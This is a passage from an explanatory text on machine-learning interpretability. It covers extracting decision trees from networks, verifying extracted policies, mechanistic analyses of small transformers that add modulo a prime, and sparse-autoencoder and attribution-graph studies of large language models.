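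A tree can be too large to understand as a whole, even with good names. One with nearly 10,000 nodes (questions and final answers) may need only about 13 questions to reach any one answer, so a person can easily follow a single run. But nobody could keep the whole tree in mind or notice that two distant branches treat similar people differently. In Creel's terms, such a tree has run transparency but little functional transparency. Babbar and colleagues cite user studies in which people found trees with fewer final answers easier to understand.

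### Growing a tree from a network's answers

If a network is more accurate than any readable model that people have trained directly, they can try to extract rules from the network. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a network. Some earlier methods worked from the network's internal units, but TREPAN only needs to choose inputs and see the outputs, so it works on any kind of model.

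TREPAN replaces the answers in the training data with the network's own answers, then looks for questions that separate the examples by answer. An ordinary tree-building algorithm runs short of data as it goes deeper, because each question divides the examples into smaller groups. TREPAN can generate more examples when it needs them. To choose a question for men over 60 with high blood pressure, for instance, it generates random patients who fit that description and runs the network on them until it has at least 1,000 cases.

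A question can also have the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which would take several ordinary yes-or-no questions to express. TREPAN tries to add each new question where it would most improve fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree gives the same output as the network. It scores each node by multiplying the share of cases that reach the node by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A node that 40% of cases reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A node that 10% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN adds a question there first.

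Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets, limiting each tree to 15 questions. C4.5 is a standard greedy algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data. All figures are for cases not used in training.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Recognising promoters (switches for genes) in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
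| Recognising DNA that codes for proteins | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The network beat C4.5 on every task, by 13.5 points for heart disease, but the extracted trees recovered most of that gap. The results therefore contradict Rudin less than they first seem to. A readable tree with nearly 82% accuracy existed for heart disease, and C4.5 did not find it. The extracted trees were still 1.4 to 3 points less accurate than the networks, though a better search might remove some of that loss. For protein-coding DNA, the extracted tree was also far smaller than C4.5's, with 10 questions against 155.

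TREPAN can miss how a network behaves on cases unlike its training data, as the one-unit loan network shows. TREPAN makes up cases by drawing each random value from a distribution that matches the training data. The bank's records contain no incomes near 1,030 (in thousands of dollars), so TREPAN would almost never try one. It would probably produce a tree that requires an income of at least 30 and no missed payments. The tree would match the network on every past applicant, and a loan officer who read it would conclude that the network follows the bank's rule.

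### Verifying a tree that plays Pong

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) extracts trees from control policies, which choose an action in each situation, such as moving a paddle left or right in the video game Pong. A network first learns the policy by trial and error, and an algorithm called VIPER then trains a tree to imitate it.

A tree trained only on the network's recorded games makes small mistakes, which lead to positions that the network never reached. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, looks up what the network would have done in each position the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and trains a new tree. It also gives more weight to positions where a wrong move would do more harm, such as when the ball is about to pass the paddle. As a result, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong,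 while an earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967. (Both trees used quantities such as the ball's position and speed instead of pixels.) *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees are larger than necessary for how well they perform.

Extracting a tree is useful when someone wants a proof. Bastani and colleagues also built a simpler Pong, in which a single player keeps a ball bouncing, and extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. They then wrote the rules of the game and the tree as logical formulas and used a solver to look for any starting position from which the tree would lose. The solver found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. They repaired the tree by adding one question at the top to choose a safer move. The solver then proved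 that the repaired tree never loses when the ball starts in the upper half of the screen within a given range of speeds. Each check took less than five seconds.

This repair is much closer to ordinary programming than retraining an ACAS Xu network would be. Trees are also faster to verify. For each of five positions in Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated in under three seconds how much the inputs could change before the tree output a different move. When they ran Reluplex on a network trained for the same game, it took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

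The proof applies only to the tree. The losing position that the solver found in the simple game did not defeat the original network, and Bastani and colleagues say they cannot tell whether other positions would. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree to play. The tree did as well as the network in Pong, but in a simulation of a running robot it scored about 4% less and had 9,757 nodes.

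### What 95% fidelity can hide

Suppose a court keeps its network and uses an extracted tree only to explain the network's predictions. The tree has 95% fidelity on 10,000 defendants, so its output differs from the network's for 500 of them. These 500 may be spread evenly among the defendants, or they may all belong to one group of 600, such as young women with several prior offences.

| | People | Tree matches network | Fidelity |
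|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 600 | 100 | 16.7% |
| Everyone else | 9,400 | 9,400 | 100% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

For this group, the tree is wrong five times out of six. Reporting fidelity separately for each group would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to check this one.

Fidelity also differs from accuracy. On the promoter data, the network was right in 90.6% of cases, the tree was right in 87.6%, and the two agreed in 85.7%. Since there are only two possible answers, the tree was right and the network wrong in about 5.7% of cases, which count toward the tree's accuracy but against its fidelity to the network.

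Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the black box perfectly, the black box would be unnecessary. If the explanation is wrong for a tenth of cases, she says, people can trust neither it nor the black box. She concludes that the court should use the readable model to make the decisions.

Rudin's argument is too strong in one respect, because anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree about a particular defendant. The court could identify all 500 mismatches and withhold the tree's explanation in those cases. But agreement on the output doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the output. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the Florida data, so a model that used race could imitate one that used only age and history. Rudin thinks ProPublica mistook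 agreement for faithfulness when it fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores and treated the result as evidence that COMPAS itself depended on race. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

A summary can still be useful. Craven and Shavlik point out that a network may find a relationship in scientific data that nobody had noticed, and that a tree extracted from the network can reveal it. A biologist who learns from a tree that a stretch of DNA seems to matter can test it in a laboratory, so it makes little difference to her if the tree misdescribes the network in one case out of ten. A defendant has no such test, and she needs the reason for her own score, which an average over other people doesn't provide.

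### Questions that are easier to answer for a tree

People often say that trees are easier to interpret than networks without saying what this means. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives one precise definition, based on how much computation it takes to answer certain questions about a decision when every input is a yes or a no.

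The CORELS list predicts a new charge for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences. One question is how few inputs would have to change to reverse the prediction. Changing one is enough, because the list predicts no new charge for a woman of the same age and record. Another question is which inputs form the smallest set that guarantees the prediction, whatever the others are. Here, they are his sex and his age band. A third question is how many combinations of the other inputs lead to a prediction of a new charge when some, such as his sex, are fixed.

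In the table, "fast" means that the time grows at a manageable rate (polynomially) with the size of the model. A linear model here compares its weighted total with a threshold.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs guarantee the decision? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
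| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | NP-complete | fast | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How many combinations give a positive decision? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Finding a violation in an ACAS Xu network is also an NP-complete problem. For coNP-complete problems, a "no" answer is easy to confirm instead of a "yes". #P-complete problems require counting all the solutions, which computer scientists believe is harder than finding one.

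With a tree, a program can quickly find the smallest change that would reverse the man's prediction. It goes through the tree's final answers one by one, counts how many of his inputs would have to change to reach each opposite answer, and takes the lowest count. For the 769-node Pong tree, that would mean checking 385 final answers. A network has no such list to go through. With 44 yes-or-no inputs, there are over a million ways to change exactly five of them, and no known method always avoids a search of this kind.

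Finding the smallest guaranteeing set, however, is NP-complete even for a tree, and is faster for a linear model. Barceló and colleagues also show, under a further unproven assumption, that finding the smallest change is harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. They present these results as a study of worst-case computation for single decisions, and don't claim to capture what people find understandable.

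The results also measure time against the size of the model, which favours trees on tasks that need an enormous one. Suppose the rule is to approve anyone who meets at least 50 out of 100 conditions. A linear model can do this with a single unit, and a person can understand the rule from one sentence. An ordinary decision tree must check at least 50 conditions before reaching any answer, so it needs at least 2⁵⁰ endpoints, or about a million billion. A program could answer questions about that tree in time proportional to its size, but the tree would be too large to store or read.

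## Recovering the algorithm of a small network that adds

Adding two numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113) is another task that has a short rule but needs an enormous decision tree. A tree that tests one number at a time needs a separate endpoint for each of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. A neural network can also learn the task, perhaps by a method that a person could write down in a few lines. An algorithm such as TREPAN would miss that method because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find such methods by working out what a network's units and weights do.

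In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares this work to reverse engineering. A compiler turns source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions without the programmer's names or comments. Someone without the source can often work out what the program does from the binary. In Olah's comparison, the network's weights correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and its activations to the computer's memory.

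The comparison with programs gives a reason for optimism. A program's code is a finite description of what it does on every possible input, even though nobody can examine it on all of them. A network's weights describe its behavior in the same way. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights, but people have understood very large binaries too. Olah concludes that understanding a network will be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and that nobody should expect a short answer.

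The instruction y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for, so a reverse engineer has to start by dividing a program's memory into variables and working out what each one represents. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so its meaning depends on what those two activations represent.

The comparison with programs becomes less accurate here. Most bytes in a computer's memory hold one thing, partly because processors work on whole bytes. Similarly, ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes training more likely to give each unit its own role. But many units respond to several unrelated things, possibly because overlapping concepts lets the network store more of them than it has units (the superposition hypothesis). A deeper difference, which Olah points out in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*,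 is that training goes straight from an objective to the weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". A reverse engineer knows that the variables in a binary once had names, but nobody can be sure of this for a network.

### Adding with angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a readable method in a network that adds modulo 113. The network is a small transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer represents each input item as a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention layers move information between the items, and ordinary layers of units then process that information. This network has a single attention layer followed by 512 ReLU units. It takes two numbers, a and b, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the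 pairs and tested it on the rest.

The method works like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the hour hand goes past 12 and starts again. In the same way, one can place the numbers from 0 to p − 1 evenly around a circle and add their angles. The number a gets the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus and k, the frequency, is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network's calculation has four steps:

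1. The embedding turns a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. The attention layer and the units combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. The last weights give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This takes only a weighted sum, because the cosines and sines of c's angle are the same for every input and can be built into the weights.
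4. The network adds up the scores for several values of k.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the right answer.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1. Neighbouring numbers are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with a cosine of −0.223 and a sine of −0.975. The number 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with a cosine of −0.901 and a sine of −0.434. For the total angle, the identities give

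cosine: (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.22
sine: (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.97

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the angle of the number 2 on the circle. The table shows the score of every possible answer, first for k = 1, then for k = 2, then for both together.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
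| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer outscores the second-best answer by 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with two. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give the second-best answer a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, so a very small error could change the result. Using several frequencies widens the gap because different wrong answers score well at each frequency.

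### Finding the angles in the weights

Nanda and colleagues noticed that activations throughout the network rise and fall regularly as the inputs change. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were significant in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

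They then checked each step. Certain weighted sums of the 512 activations should equal the cosine and sine of the total angle, up to a constant factor. For the five frequencies, the predicted curves accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in these sums. The sum of five cosines in step 4 accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores. Most of the individual units (433) also closely followed a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency.

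A good fit could be a coincidence, so the researchers also changed the network, much as a programmer changes a line to see whether it matters. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. When they replaced the 433 units with their formulas, the error rose by only 3% and the accuracy stayed the same. These results are strong evidence that the explanation accurately describes how the network works.

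The explanation also showed that the network had begun to learn the algorithm long before this was visible in tests. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later became able to answer new ones, a pattern called grokking. Accuracy on new pairs stayed low for more than 9,000 passes through the training data and then rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and found that the circuit for adding angles had begun to form after about 1,400 passes. Accuracy rose suddenly when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit.

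Other networks use related methods. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis from modular addition to other mathematical operations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network uses the same trigonometric identities to add numbers shown as pictures.

### The same sums by another method

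Networks that learn to add don't always use this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. One had a normal attention layer and used the method above, which they call the Clock. In another, they fixed the attention to always give both numbers equal weight. This network also placed the numbers on circles and got every sum right, but it used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

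The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. In the example modulo 7, four pairs of numbers add up to 2, and their midpoints all lie on one straight line through the centre.

| Pair | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.90 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 and 6 | 0.22 |

Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on, as if the circle were a pizza cut into slices. This requires absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. The Clock requires multiplication, which the attention layer can do if its attention pattern isn't held constant.

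Unlike the Clock, the Pizza scores the right answer lower for some pairs of numbers than for others. Its score is the Clock's score multiplied by the distance in the table, so on this circle the right answer scores 0.90 for 4 + 5 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6. The network compensates by using more circles, on which different pairs are close together. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. The Clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right. Within a single circle of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for 75%.

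Both networks give the same answers, so testing their answers can't tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues found that strong attention favours the Clock, while weak attention or a wider network favours the Pizza. Some networks seem to mix the two, and many use neither. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers placed the numbers on circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisting curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed study of these for later.

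Programs can also do the same task by different methods, such as different ways of sorting a list, but a programmer can see from the source which one a program uses. With networks, an explanation of one may be wrong for another with nearly the same design. Zhong and colleagues partly solved this problem with a short calculation that can sort new networks into the two types. It tests whether a small change to either number's embedding affects the scores in almost the same way, which is true of the Pizza network but not the Clock network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract description that covers the methods.

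### Testing the methods on compiled programs

Reverse engineers of ordinary software can practise on a binary whose source code they have. Trained networks come with no source code to check an explanation against, so it is hard to tell whether a method for explaining them works. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can compare a method's explanation with the known program.

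The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One program sorts a list of different numbers by counting, for each number, how many others are smaller, and then moving the number to that position, counting from 0. In the list 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so 30 moves to position 2, 10 to position 0 and 20 to position 1. Tracr compiles the counting into an attention layer and a layer of units, and the moving into a second attention layer. A researcher can then apply an interpretability method to the weights and compare its explanation with the program.

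Compiled networks are tidier than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own separate activations. To make the networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues used training to squeeze the variables into fewer activations. The compressed networks dropped unneeded variables and had the less important ones share activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and converts compiled transformers into ones whose weights have the same statistical distribution as trained weights. It also describes two collections of test programs, one with 86 programs and the other with 121 that the language model GPT-4 wrote. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to work on trained ones, but a method that succeeds might still fail on a trained network that represents information in a way no programmer would choose.

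### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Another way to check an explanation is to use it in a proof. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

The attention layer gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network outputs the number with the most weight. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. If the input is 49, 50, 49, 49, the number 50 gets 3.4/6.4, or 53%, of the total weight.

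Running the network on every input proves its accuracy exactly, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the explanation to skip most of the computation, and assumes the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. For example, Gross and colleagues prove that a network of this design gives the right answer for 20, 50, 30, 10 if it does so for every similar input with the same largest number, the same last number, and at most one other number, such as 20, 50, 20, 10. The proof then only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs rely on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, and treat many of the smaller numbers as a group.

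| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

Like interval bounds, the cruder estimates in the last row add up worst cases that cannot occur on the same input.

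Researchers can also use a guarantee of this kind to grade an explanation. In some of the networks, attention depends on a number's size more exactly than in others. Proofs of the same length tended to guarantee a higher accuracy for these networks, because less of their behavior was left to worst-case assumptions. Unlike Reluplex's proofs, these get shorter as people understand the network better. Gross and colleagues admit, though, that the proofs did not lead them to any qualitatively new insight.

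Gross and colleagues worry most about noise. Every explanation leaves small errors, which largely cancel out in a real network. Without a reason why they cancel, a proof has to allow for all of them adding up. When the researchers simplified several sets of weights separately, each error was small, but the worst-case total was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors cancel. If so, the problem would get worse with each layer added to these one-layer networks.

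### From networks back to code

Explaining the adding network took a great deal of manual work. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the whole process with MIPS, a system that turns a trained network into a Python program. MIPS works on recurrent networks, which go through a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers as memory.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task, then simplifies its weights without changing what it computes. Next it records the network's memory states on many inputs and looks for a pattern. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, enough to represent two yes-or-no values. In this network, they were the digit to output and the digit to carry. In other networks the states form a grid that represents whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7,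 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2. Once MIPS has replaced the states with yes-or-no values or whole numbers, it can list what the network does in each case and search for the simplest formula that fits.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded any task that the networks could not learn perfectly, so the other 30 were failures to recover the code. They also gave examples from the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, and it wrote correct programs for 30 of the 62. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Newer language models are much better programmers, so this comparison is out of date. But MIPS derives its program from the network's internal states, while a language model that sees only examples proposes a program that would give the same answers.

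Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, do the reverse of what Tracr does by translating an ordinary trained transformer into a version of RASP. The translation is exact if one normalising step in the network is close enough to linear, but it can be very long because it lists every path that information can take through the layers. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then removed every line they could and replaced tables of weights with simple named operations, as long as the program still gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. The three remaining lines count how often each character occurs and pick the highest count.

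Another program handles strings of opening and closing brackets nested at most four deep. It compares how many of each have occurred so far. A closing bracket may come next if there are more opening ones, an opening bracket if the difference is less than four, and the end of the string if the numbers are equal.

The method worked only for networks that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training. Such networks existed for eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, and Huang and colleagues could decompile networks for all eight. They also tried 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow simple rules. Networks could handle longer strings for 14 of these languages, and decompilation succeeded for nine of those 14.

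Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to the networks, which probably contain no short program to recover. That is plausible, but it limits what decompilation can do for safety, because the method fails on the networks people most want to inspect, those that might go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Like an extracted tree, the program may also differ from the network, in up to one case in ten under the 90% threshold. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be a short program, though it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

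### The cost of searching for circuits

The search is difficult partly because it is so large. The adding network has 512 units in its main layer, so there are about 10¹⁵⁴ groups of them that might form a circuit. Checking even one group is hard, because proving that it gives the same output as the full network on every input is the same kind of problem as verifying the aircraft networks.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this search problem are intractable even for simple layered networks, and that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help. Some more modest questions are tractable. These results concern the worst case, and the networks people study may be easier. Practical methods, including the one Huang and colleagues used to remove lines, find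 a small circuit by training adjustable switches on the connections, but they don't guarantee that it is the smallest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

### A network with 432 weights

Researchers have not yet managed to explain some tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published a collection of them. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC wants an explanation good enough to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, using no more computation than estimating the accuracy equally well by testing the network on random examples.

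| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. ARC worked out that the network with 10 weights compares the two numbers, but on some inputs gives one of them about 0.05% too much weight. From this, ARC calculated that the network should be wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate.

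ARC found that five of the 16 units in the network with 432 weights track the largest number so far, in most cases leaving out one recent number. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the result only if that number is the largest, and the result is then the second-largest so far. But most of the other 11 units have many more connections, and ARC could not turn its partial explanation into a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

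The adding network has more than 200,000 weights, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Modular addition has a regular structure that the same few waves can capture for every pair of numbers. ARC's standard is also stricter, because it requires calculating a network's accuracy from the explanation, while Nanda and colleagues only had to test theirs by experiment.

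ARC could also correct the networks it understood. For lists of two numbers, it wrote down weights, all 1 or −1, with which the network makes no mistakes. One unit ends up with the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and the other with the amount by which the first exceeds the second. For lists of three, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

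## Reading the neurons and circuits of large language models

The network that adds modulo 113 has 512 units in its main layer, while Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, has about 1.6 million units across its layers. Both are transformers. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for each possible next token.

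Researchers usually call the units neurons. To find out what a neuron does, they collect the passages that activate it most and look for something the passages share, but they have often found nothing. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* described a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. If most neurons are like this one, a programmer who added a version of MYCIN's HOW command to the model could fill in its explanations only with lists of things that have no visible connection.

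### How two neurons can hold five concepts

The leading explanation was superposition, in which concepts overlap so that more of them fit into a network. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons and five concepts. The concepts could be dog, apple, heart, eye and star, placed in that order around a unit circle, 72 degrees apart, with each point's two coordinates giving the activations of the two neurons. A later layer can check for a concept by adding the two activations, weighted by that concept's coordinates. If only one concept is present, the result is the cosine of the angle between it and the one being checked.

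| Present in the text | dog | apple | heart | eye | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the later layer correctly detects a dog when only a dog is present. When a dog and a heart are both present, it misses both and detects an apple, which lies between them on the circle. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. Most concepts rarely do, since any one sentence involves very few of them. Anthropic's researchers tested the idea on a tiny network that had to store 400 concepts with 30 neurons.

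The first neuron's activation is 1 for a dog, 0.31 for an apple or a star, and −0.81 for a heart or an eye. Someone who collected its strongest inputs would find dogs, followed by apples and stars, and would see no reason for the grouping. The grouping is arbitrary, because the network would have worked equally well with the concepts in any other order around the circle.

### Separating the concepts again

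A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

f = ReLU(Ex − t)
rebuilt x = Df
cost = squared error of the rebuilt x + λ × sum of the features

Training adjusts the weights E and D and the thresholds t to minimize the loss. The penalty λ pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, much as the penalty in CORELS keeps a rule list short. Researchers then look at the passages that activate each feature and name it.

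On the circle, five features with a threshold of 0.31 are enough. A dog at full strength gives the dog feature a value of 0.69 and leaves the other four at zero, and multiplying by 1.45 rebuilds the activations exactly. But a dog at half strength gives the feature only 0.19, which rebuilds a strength of 0.28 instead of 0.5, and any strength below 0.31 is rebuilt as zero.

Anthropic used the method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences and legal language. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet. Even these were too few to cover everything the model knew. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

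Researchers can measure the combined damage from missing concepts and weak signals by replacing the model's original activations with the rebuilt ones and letting it continue. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a single autoencoder usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. OpenAI estimated about a tenth for its autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Studying a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers at once, which may increase the damage. Bushnaq thought few outsiders realised how large the damage was, because papers usually reported it on a scale that made it look small.

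Like a decision tree extracted from a network, the autoencoder is a readable stand-in that may leave out something important. A readable feature may not even reflect anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, as scientists do with other hypotheses.

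### From Dallas to Austin

Naming the features doesn't show how the model uses them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a layer of neurons instead of rebuilding the activations it reads. Its features can therefore replace the layer's calculation. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, each of which could contribute to every later layer.

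For each prompt, the researchers corrected the transcoder's errors by adding back the difference between its output and the real model's, and copied the attention patterns from the real model's run. With the corrections and attention patterns held fixed, the effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. They removed the features that had little effect on the answer, grouped similar ones by hand, and drew the rest as an attribution graph.

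One prompt asked Haiku to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin", and the graph shows how:

1. Features for Dallas, with some help from features for "state", activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features that promote saying the name of a capital.
3. The features for Texas and for saying a capital together activate features that promote saying "Austin".

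The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin", so the model may partly rely on having seen the two names together.

If the features for Texas carry the intermediate step, replacing them should change the answer predictably. The researchers recorded features for other places on similar prompts, such as one about the state containing Oakland. They then reran the Dallas prompt, switching off the Texas features and putting the recorded ones in their place.

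| Features in place of Texas | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| California | Sacramento |
| Georgia | Atlanta |
| British Columbia | Victoria |
| China | Beijing |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

This is strong evidence for the two steps, because a model that only associated Dallas with Austin would not be expected to answer "Sacramento". The features for places that aren't US states had to be stronger than usual to change the answer.

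An attribution graph resembles MYCIN's history tree, except that researchers name its parts afterwards and the graph omits some of what happened. It shows where attention moved information but not why attention went there. It also describes a single prompt, so it mostly provides run transparency. Even on short prompts, a researcher needed a few hours to make sense of a graph. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from these successes.

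### Training a model to be readable

Another possibility is to train a model that is easier to read in the first place. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to every number in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

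For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then deleted as much of each model as they could without losing its ability to do the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall accuracy. In one task, the model had to end a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. It uses a method that a programmer might have written. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another tells single from double. An attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

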